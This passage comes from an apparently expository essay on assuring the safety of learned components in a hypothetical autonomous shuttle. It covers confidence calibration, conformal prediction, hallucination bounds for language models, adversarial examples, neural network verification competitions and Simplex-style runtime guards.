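| Birds, 200 species | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |

One explanation for overconfidence is that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. In one run, the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while the network's probabilities on test images became worse.

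The correction, temperature scaling, changes the network's last step. For each class k the network calculates a number zₖ, called a logit, and the softmax turns these numbers into confidences. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same constant T:

confidence in class k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 moves the confidences closer together. Engineers choose the T that gives the true labels of held-out examples the highest probability overall. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so the network's answers don't change. Guo and colleagues also tried a version with thousands of adjustable numbers, but it fitted the held-out examples too closely and raised the 110-layer network's calibration error to 25.49 percent.

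With two classes, a T of 1.45 would lower a confidence of 90 percent to 82 percent and so close the gap in the example bin. It would also lower 99.999 percent to 99.96 percent. For a "no person ahead" output, that raises the stated chance of a person from one in 100,000 to about one in 2,800, so the shuttle would slow down instead of being right at the threshold for driving on. The figure of one in 2,800 may itself be wrong, because the engineers probably fitted T mainly to less extreme outputs. The expected calibration error would not show whether it is correct, because with the 15 bins that Guo and colleagues used, both of the shuttle's thresholds fall in the top bin, which runs from 93.3 to 100 percent. To confirm a chance of one in 100,000 directly, the engineers would need about 300,000 outputs at that level of confidence without an error.

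These networks are now out of date. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other researchers confirmed only some of the 2017 findings, and that calibration worsens when conditions change. The shuttle's engineers would have to measure their own detector's calibration, since they could not tell from the type of network alone whether to expect overconfidence.

### Recent measurements on language models

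Language models can output their confidence in words. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 of them on 200 questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Anyone who thinks an answer has probability p of being right gets the best expected score by stating p. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with calibrated confidence. Two models beat the human tester. More reasoning and larger model size generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

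A model may also rank its chances well and still state them inaccurately. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It stated a probability for each and, after an audit excluded 13, attempted the other 87. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71 percent of the time. That is better than the 50 percent expected by chance, but it isn't evidence of calibration, because halving every stated probability would give the same result.

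Part of the overconfidence comes from post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model after it has learned to predict text. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared successive versions of four open models on multiple-choice questions. During the step that trains a model on preferences between answers, average confidence rose by about nine percentage points relative to accuracy, which hardly changed. After temperature scaling, the versions before and after this step were about equally well calibrated. Kalai and Vempala describe a similar loss of calibration in OpenAI's GPT-4 after post-training.

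### Split conformal prediction

Calibration is something engineers measure and hope will persist. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, comes with a mathematical guarantee. The component reports a prediction set, a set of possible answers, instead of a single one. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some labelled examples for calibration. With 99 such examples and a target coverage of 90 percent, it works as follows:

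1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as 1 minus the probability the network gives that label.
2. Calculate the score of the true label for each of the 99 examples and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off q. In general, with n examples and a permitted failure rate a, the cut-off is score number (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
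4. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose q is 0.70. For a clear street, the network gives "no person" a probability of 0.8 and "person" 0.2, so their scores are 0.2 and 0.8. The set contains only "no person", because only its score is below 0.70. A grey shape at dusk gets probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so both scores are below 0.70 and the set contains both labels. The shuttle drives on only when "no person" is the only label in the set.

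The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Cases drawn independently from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. The true label of the new case also has a score, making 100 in all. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most q exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. The set contains the true label in exactly those cases, so the coverage is 90 percent, and ties can only raise it.

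The proof does not require the network to be accurate or calibrated. A bad network gives high scores to true labels, which raises the cut-off and makes the sets larger. A detector with useless probabilities would often report both labels, and the shuttle would often slow down unnecessarily.

The guarantee averages over the choice of calibration examples as well as over new cases. Across different sets of 99 examples, the true coverage varies around 90 percent with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Under the formula, a failure rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration scores. With fewer, the cut-off lies beyond the largest score, and every prediction set has to include every label.

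The National Academies describe a component that reports a set of places a pedestrian might go next and gives a probability of 0.99 that the true destination is among them. To be calibrated, the set must contain the true destination for 99 percent of pedestrians. With 99 recorded walks, the conformal cut-off for this target would be the largest of the 99 scores, so a single labelling error could determine it. If the hypothetical shuttle meets ten people an hour, an average of one person every ten hours will walk somewhere outside the set. Most of these people will not walk in front of the shuttle, but its planning software would need another way to protect those who do.

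### What average coverage leaves out

Like accuracy, coverage can be high for a component that always reports "no person". The shuttle's engineers can avoid this by calibrating only on scenes with people. With 999 such scenes and a permitted failure rate of one in 1,000, the prediction set will include "person" in at least 99.9 percent of new scenes that contain a person. But this figure is an average, so the miss rate for people in dark clothes at night could still be one in ten.

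Ideally, the coverage would hold for each individual image, but no useful method can guarantee that without further assumptions. Suppose a method guarantees 90 percent coverage for every image, whatever the world is like. Take an image that the calibration examples will almost certainly not include, and imagine two worlds that differ only in whether this image shows a person. Both worlds produce the same calibration examples, so the method behaves the same way in both. To meet the guarantee in both worlds, it must include "person" at least 90 percent of the time and "no person" at least 90 percent of the time, so it must report both labels together at least 80 percent of the time. The same reasoning applies to nearly every image the camera will record, so the shuttle would slow down most of the time.

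Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani examined a weaker requirement, that coverage hold for every group that makes up at least a share d of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to keep the overall failure rate to at most a × d, so that even if every failure falls in one such group, that group's failure rate is at most a. With this method, a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 in every group as large as 1 percent requires an overall rate of at most one in 100,000, which takes at least 99,999 calibration examples and produces larger prediction sets. Barber and her co-authors proved that, for numerical predictions such as distances, no method that works for all distributions can do substantially better than the crude one.

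Engineers can partly remedy a guarantee that holds only on average by listing the groups that matter, such as night scenes or children, and calibrating separately for each. The guarantee then holds for every listed group, but not for unlisted ones. Engineers can also use a score that adapts to difficulty. For a component that estimates the distance to a pedestrian, they can divide its error by the error expected in the current conditions, which makes the interval wider in fog than in sunshine. This often spreads the failures more evenly, but the formal guarantee still covers only the average.

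Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for road data. It does not hold when conditions change, and consecutive images of one street are far from independent, so failures may come in runs.

### Why a calibrated language model must state falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala proved that language models that are good at predicting text must sometimes state falsehoods, which are commonly called hallucinations. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose a model learns from n documents that contain at most one such fact each, and let M be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

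rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where F is the number of true facts of this kind and H the number of plausible falsehoods.

The reasoning starts with M, which estimates the probability that the next fact in real text will be new, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. M is high when many facts in a sample appear only once, because the sample has then probably missed many others. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about the same total probability. Nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods, because the model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. With a million documents, an M of 20 percent, a miscalibration of 2 percent and a billion falsehoods for every fact, the model will state falsehoods at least 17.3 percent of the time when it writes about such matters.

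The theorem assumes that documents are independent and free of errors, that the model generates text without being asked a question, and that no unseen statement is much more probable than the others. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, or about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala also deny that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it, though it makes the model less calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It adds that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined every other question, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

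Calibration in this theorem compares how often a model produces a statement with how often real text contains it, whereas the shuttle needs a stated confidence that matches how often the output is right. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday and assigns the guess a probability of one in 365 will nearly always be wrong about the date, yet its confidence is accurate. The theorem therefore doesn't count against attaching calibrated confidence to outputs, though it is a reason not to take fluent text as a sign of confidence.

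### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of how developers grade their models. Most tests, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is always better than admitting ignorance. The argument does not show how much hallucination this grading produces. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

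Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 95 percent sure gains half a point on average by answering, while one that is 80 percent sure loses one point. The shuttle's thresholds follow from the same kind of comparison, with the harm of a collision as the penalty. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base penalties on real harms in general tests, because harms differ between uses and users. The engineers of a particular shuttle can at least try to do so, because their task is narrower.

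*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Moon, the four leading models in its case study declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

Moon's experiments suggest that smaller models hardly use the threshold. He tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20 to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Moon then trained one model on examples with two different thresholds. It answered 17 percent of questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31 percent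 at 0.5, although a stricter threshold should lead it to answer fewer. At 0.75 it answered 1 percent, but over 93 percent when he added a request to keep the reply short.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected these figures using labelled questions, and had an ordinary program compare them with the threshold. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the models answered 46, 17 and 4 percent of the questions, with accuracies of 71, 82 and 89 percent. These results benefited from a correction that used labels from the same questions as the evaluation. When he fitted the correction to one collection of questions and applied it to a less suitable one, the results at 0.75 were worse than declining every question. Larger models may behave differently, but for the shuttle these results favour using an ordinary program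 to apply the threshold.

Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one method that uses the critic, a second network trained to predict whether an answer will be correct. Training minimises the Brier score of the critic's predictions, so they can serve as the confidence in each answer.

### Objections and replies

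The stated probability also comes from the learned component, so it may be wrong for the same reasons as the label. Advocates can reply that engineers can check the probability against results and correct it. According to the National Academies, calibration needs comparatively little data, provided the data closely match the cases in service. This reply is good when a decision depends on whether a probability is nearer 5 or 20 percent, because a few hundred cases can settle that. It is much weaker for the shuttle, which drives on only when the chance that a person is present is below one in 100,000. Confirming such a figure takes about as much evidence as confirming a low failure rate by testing.

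Vandenburgh's objection to relying on accuracy also applies to calibrated confidence, which is likewise a rate over many outputs. The reply from decision theory is that choosing the action with the lowest expected loss each time gives the lowest average loss of any policy that uses the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities are correct. Calibrated confidence therefore justifies the shuttle's policy of driving on after such outputs, even though it does not show that this particular output is true. That may be all the justification available to an engineer choosing how the shuttle should behave, but it depends on the losses assigned to each outcome, which the people on the street did not choose.

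A single probability also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which causes irreducible error, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data. They treat a classifier's output probabilities as estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. A network may therefore output a confident "no person ahead" for an image of an overturned lorry because it has never learned what such a scene can hide. For epistemic uncertainty, the Academies recommend methods such as ensembles, in which engineers train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But networks trained on the same photographs may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then wrongly suggest low uncertainty.

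## The view that properties of the component should be proved

A test record, a set of similar training examples and a calibrated probability all support the shuttle's next output with evidence about other cases. Advocates of formal verification instead examine the component itself. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can sometimes prove a claim about it for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested.

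Hume's argument does not rule out such proofs. He accepted that reasoning alone can establish any claim whose denial is a contradiction. The claim that a particular network never outputs more than 1 when its inputs lie between 0 and 1 is of this kind, because arithmetic on the network's parameters determines whether it is true. Deduction can therefore replace induction for any property that engineers can state precisely in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. The main dispute is whether they can state the properties that matter for safety in those terms.

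### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make accurate image classifiers fail by changing the pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can find one by calculating, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss, then changing every pixel slightly in that direction and repeating the process.

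Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. Suppose part of a network sums 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by either 0.01 or −0.01. The smallest change to a pixel in an ordinary digital image is 1/255. If an attacker changes every pixel by that amount in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by 150,000 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.015. Testing a network with random noise may therefore miss a harmful change of the same size.

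Testing every possible change is out of the question. An image with 150,528 pixel values has up to 10⁷¹'⁸²⁰ versions in which each value differs by at most one step. The property that engineers want to prove is local robustness. A network N is locally robust at an image x, for a permitted change ε, if

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a program has proved local robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracy for networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible.

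| Test images | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The program ran out of time on 6.6 percent of the images in the first row. Even if the network were robust on all of them, its certified accuracy would be below 73 percent. Protection against larger changes also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. The network trained for changes of 8/255 misclassifies 43 percent of them. A shuttle with such a detector would be safer from attackers but would make far more mistakes when no one is attacking it.

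### How a program proves a property

Many networks are built from ReLUs, simple units that return a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A very small network might have two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. The crudest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives at most 1 and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle whether y can exceed 1.5. It is loose because it allows both ReLUs to reach 1 at once, which would require a to be larger than b and b larger than a.

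Splitting the problem into two cases removes this impossible combination. If a is at least as large as b, the second ReLU gives 0 and y equals a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first ReLU gives 0 and y equals b − a, which is also at most 1. Since y equals 1 when a is 1 and b is 0, the true maximum is 1. The requirement therefore holds for all infinitely many pairs of inputs.

Interval bounds are an example of relaxation, in which a program replaces the network with a simpler description that allows every output the network can give, and perhaps others. If nothing in the simpler description breaks the requirement, the network cannot break it either. The leading programs use a tighter relaxation made of straight lines. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so

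y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

This gives the exact maximum without any splitting, because the lines preserve the fact that one ReLU's input is the negative of the other's. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true function build up from layer to layer. Programs therefore combine relaxation with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Calculate a bound on the output over the whole region. If the bound meets the requirement, the proof is finished.
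2. If it does not, search for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the requirement. Finding one shows that the property is false.
3. If the search fails, choose a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative and treat the two cases separately. Dividing the range of one of the network's inputs also works.
4. Repeat the procedure for each case until every case has a proof or one of them produces a counterexample.

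A network with 300 undecided ReLUs could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that a method that is fast for every network is unlikely to exist. They showed how to turn a well-known kind of logic puzzle into a network. Each variable in the puzzle is either true (1) or false (0), and each clause requires at least one of three variables to be true. For a clause with the variables p, q and r, a single ReLU is enough:

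1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

This equals 1 if at least one of the variables is 1, and 0 if none is. A clause that requires a variable to be false uses 1 − p in place of p. The network then adds up the results for n clauses, and the total can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. A program that could always determine quickly whether a network can output n would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly.

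Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but every known method for finding one can take time that grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. This result concerns the hardest possible networks, and the ones engineers train may be much easier.

### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tried their program, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 networks to replace the table, which together took up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its outputs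 are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier programs for verifying networks had handled only 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer.

Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with another aircraft directly ahead. The proofs took about 11 hours in total. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex needed far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases because splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

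After about 11 hours, Reluplex also found a counterexample to a property of a single network. The property was that if the two aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should advise either the same turn or "clear of conflict". For the counterexample, the network advised neither, contradicting the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

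These proofs concern only the advice. They do not establish that following it prevents collisions, a question Katz and colleagues left to future work.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Verification programs have become much faster since then. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition, they try to prove or disprove properties of networks within a time limit for each problem. Seven programs finished the 2025 edition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and the 2026 ranking lists 13. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent.

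The 2026 competition included the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 combinations of network and property. Three programs settled every combination within the 116-second limit, including those involving the one property for which Reluplex had reached no answer. The winner's results on other networks were mixed.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
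| Indoor object recognition with a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly two-valued parameters | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition's overview, and at least four programs had entered for it in 2025. The properties concern particular photographs, and the changes they cover range from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain more complicated operations, and their proposers had removed the easy cases. No program proved any of the traffic sign classifiers robust at any of the images tested, although one of these classifiers identifies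 about 96 percent of German signs correctly.

The proven regions can also be very small. For the indoor networks, the properties cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a shuttle moving at five metres a second travels in two millionths of a second.

### Stating what to prove

ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are physical quantities. Engineers can write "the other aircraft is close and directly ahead" as a few inequalities on distance and direction. The shuttle's detector receives only pixels, and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. If somebody could, the shuttle might not need a learned detector. This specification problem is the most serious objection to relying on proof, and faster verification programs would not solve it.

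People can get a property wrong even when the inputs are simple. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice. Engineers therefore need to validate the properties themselves as well as prove that the networks satisfy them.

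One reply is that engineers can prove partial properties without defining a pedestrian. For example, networks from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties specified for them require the estimate to move in the right direction when a measurement changes, and others require it to stay within a stated range when the inputs lie within stated ranges. Several programs settled all 62 cases, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17, so checking partial properties can reveal faults.

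The competition required that at least one box reported by a simplified object detector still identify the object after any permitted change to the pixels. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. A similar property would be useful for the shuttle's detector, but the detector could satisfy it for every photograph in the test set and still miss a pedestrian in a new scene.

### Robustness and accuracy

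A detector that always reports "no person ahead" is locally robust at every image, because no change to the pixels alters its output. When the output for the original image is wrong, a proof of local robustness shows that the detector makes the same mistake throughout the region around it. Certified accuracy avoids this by counting only correctly classified images, but someone must first label the images.

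Certified accuracy is also a test result. A figure of 66 percent describes 10,000 labelled photographs, and applying it to new photographs requires the same assumption about their source as any other test. The next image from the shuttle's camera will almost certainly lie outside every region the engineers have checked. A fast enough program could check each new image during operation, but this would show only that nearby images get the same output, not that the output is correct.

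Robustness can even conflict with accuracy. Suppose that two images show the same street at night, one with a person in dark clothes and one with nobody there, and that no pixel differs between them by more than 8/255. A detector that is locally robust at the image of the empty street for changes of that size must give the same output for both images, so it is wrong about one of them. Engineers can choose a smaller permitted change, but the right size depends on the scene, and nobody has a general rule for setting it. As with the safety condition on knowledge, distance in pixels does not reliably measure how alike two situations are.

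These objections limit what a proof of robustness shows, but the proof is still useful against an attacker. An attacker who makes small changes to a camera image cannot alter the output if the changed image stays within the proven region. Random testing cannot give that assurance, because the attacker searches for the inputs that random tests miss.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a limited number of digits. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, so the same network may produce different outputs on two chips. A chip could therefore calculate y as 1.0000001 despite a proof that y never exceeds 1.

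Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues had the program measure its accumulated error and restore the calculation when the error exceeded one in a million. They acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct result.

The problem remained in 2026. The competition's organisers ran each claimed counterexample through one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 10⁻⁴, they put the case in a separate category and did not let it overturn another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no verdict on such borderline cases holds for every implementation.

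Engineers can largely deal with rounding by proving a slightly stricter requirement than they need. For the small network above, a proof that y is at most 1 leaves ample room below the limit of 1.5. Some programs, including the verifier PyRAT, can also account for rounding within the proof.

Verifiers may also contain programming errors. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for the program that finished fourth in 2026, and one for the winner. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported 200 proofs, compared with 123 for the winner. The proposers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a false claim of proof on the vision transformers would probably go unnoticed.

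A verifier could instead write out its proof for a much simpler program to check, so engineers would need to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the model of the world

A more ambitious programme addresses the specification problem by stating the requirement in terms of the world instead of the pixels. David Dalrymple proposed it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with co-authors including Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex, and Szegedy. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm.

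For the shuttle, the specification might say that it never hits an object that was at least five metres ahead when the detector reported it. A simple world model gives the stopping distance as

d = vt + v²/(2r)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and r the rate at which the shuttle slows down. At five metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a slowing rate of 4 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops in 1 + 3.125, or about 4.1 metres. The engineers can therefore prove that it stops in time for a stationary object. On wet leaves, however, the slowing rate might be only 2 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance would be about 7.3 metres. The shuttle could then hit the object even though the proof contains no mistake.

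The proof still relies on induction, because the engineers measured the figure of 4 metres per second squared on certain roads on certain days and assume that it will hold on other roads. The proof also applies only once the detector has reported the object, so it does not cover a person whom the detector misses.

To include the detector, the world model would have to describe what the camera sees. Some problems in the 2026 competition do this with a second learned component. In one, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator is trained to produce these images given the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so engineers can state properties of it without mentioning pixels. Nine programs settled all 60 cases, proving 59 of them.

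Those proofs cover every image that the generator can draw within the stated ranges, but the generator also learned from examples. If its training examples included no snow, it may be unable to draw a snow-covered taxiway, and the proofs would not apply to one. In another problem, a small network trained to imitate a drone's motion replaces the equations of flight, and the winner proved 68 stability properties relative to that network. In both problems, whether the proofs apply in practice depends on whether the learned model of the component's surroundings generalises.

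Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They argue that preventing faults, instead of catching them during operation, requires a strong understanding of the system's context and requirements, and a way to ensure that the system implements those requirements correctly. They think neither is currently feasible for machine learning.

Advocates can answer part of this criticism, because the ACAS Xu results show that a proof does not require anyone to understand why a network has its particular parameters. Bloomfield and Rushby's point about context is much harder to answer. A world model for a town centre would have to cover what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers may do, and no result in the competition comes close to covering that.

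Even so, a proof can make the remaining assumptions easier to find and check. The shuttle's engineers can measure the road's grip before each trip and lower the speed limit when the grip is poor. At three metres a second, the shuttle would stop in less than three metres even on the wet leaves. But the engineers have no comparable way to check whether a generator can produce an image of every pedestrian who will appear in front of the camera.

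## The view that safety should rest on guards around the component

The shuttle's detector may still miss a pedestrian, however much engineers prove about it. Bloomfield and Rushby assume this and look for ways to keep the shuttle safe anyway. Under their approach, engineers don't have to show that the output "no person ahead" is correct if they can show that another part of the shuttle would stop it in time when the output is wrong.

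### Tolerating faults instead of preventing them

Engineers have three strategies for dealing with faults. Fault avoidance means understanding a system well enough to build it with few or no faults. Fault tolerance means assuming that a part will sometimes go wrong and catching the error before it causes a failure. Failure management means limiting the harm when an error gets through, for example by stopping a failed train.

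Conventional safety-critical systems rely mainly on avoidance and use tolerance mostly for broken hardware. Bloomfield and Rushby consider avoidance infeasible for learned components, so they make tolerance the main strategy, with simpler components guarding the learned ones. They call this the dependability perspective.

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast the dependability perspective with the trustworthiness perspective, which seeks assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, analysis, testing and built-in restrictions. In their view, advocates of trustworthiness often fail to assess realistically how much harm an error could do and how much confidence is needed to rule it out. The two perspectives are ends of a scale, and a system's place on it depends on how much its safety argument relies on the quality of the learned component. At the dependability end the argument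 doesn't rely on it at all, so the shuttle's engineers would assume that the detector may report anything. Engineers treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in a similar way long before they used learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end but concede that many systems need both perspectives, since a guard may itself need a learned component to perceive its surroundings.

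### The Simplex architecture

Many guarded systems follow a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, characterises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In the shuttle, it would have four parts:

1. The primary controller, which uses learned components, proposes a command, such as "continue at five metres a second". Nobody has verified it.
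2. The backup controller is a simple program that engineers have verified. All it can do is brake.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the shuttle would reach by the next check if it obeyed the primary controller.
4. The switch passes on the primary controller's command if that state is safe, and otherwise gives control to the backup.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

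u = u_primary if next(x, u_primary) is in C, and u = u_backup otherwise

Here u is the command that reaches the brakes and motor, x is the current state of the shuttle and its surroundings, next(x, u_primary) is the predicted state, and C is the set of safe states. For the rule to work, C must contain only states from which the backup can still prevent a collision.

If the shuttle starts in C, it never collides, provided the monitor has the correct state x and predicts the next one correctly. At each check, if the primary controller's command would keep the shuttle in C, the shuttle follows it and is still in C at the next check. Otherwise, the backup takes over while the shuttle is still in C, where braking is sure to work. This holds whatever the primary controller proposes, so nobody needs to know how that controller works.

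Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, the simple one always runs on time, and it works despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible. His working example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex, specially developed normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary controller can handle.

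Engineers disagree about which parts need verification. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Another makes no assumption about the backup. Its systems repeatedly calculate a safe trajectory during operation and can always revert to the latest one. For example, a shuttle of this kind would store a checked braking path and follow it whenever it failed to find a new one.

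### When the shuttle has to switch

At five metres a second on wet leaves, the shuttle needs about 7.3 metres to stop. A monitor that waited until an obstacle was 7.3 metres away would often switch too late, because the shuttle keeps moving between checks and the primary controller may even speed it up. To leave the primary controller in charge until the next check, the monitor should require

gap > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)t + (v + aT)²/(2r)

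where v is the speed, T the time between checks, a the greatest acceleration that the motor can produce, t the delay before braking and r the rate of slowing. The first two terms give the distance the shuttle may cover before the next check, and the others give its stopping distance from the higher speed. With ten checks a second, an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a slowing rate of 2 metres per second squared, the required gap is 0.505 + 1.02 + 6.50, or about 8.0 metres.

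If the gap is 7.5 metres, a monitor with the simpler rule would let the primary controller continue. A tenth of a second later, the gap could be 7.0 metres and the shuttle would need 7.5 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 1.5 metres a second.

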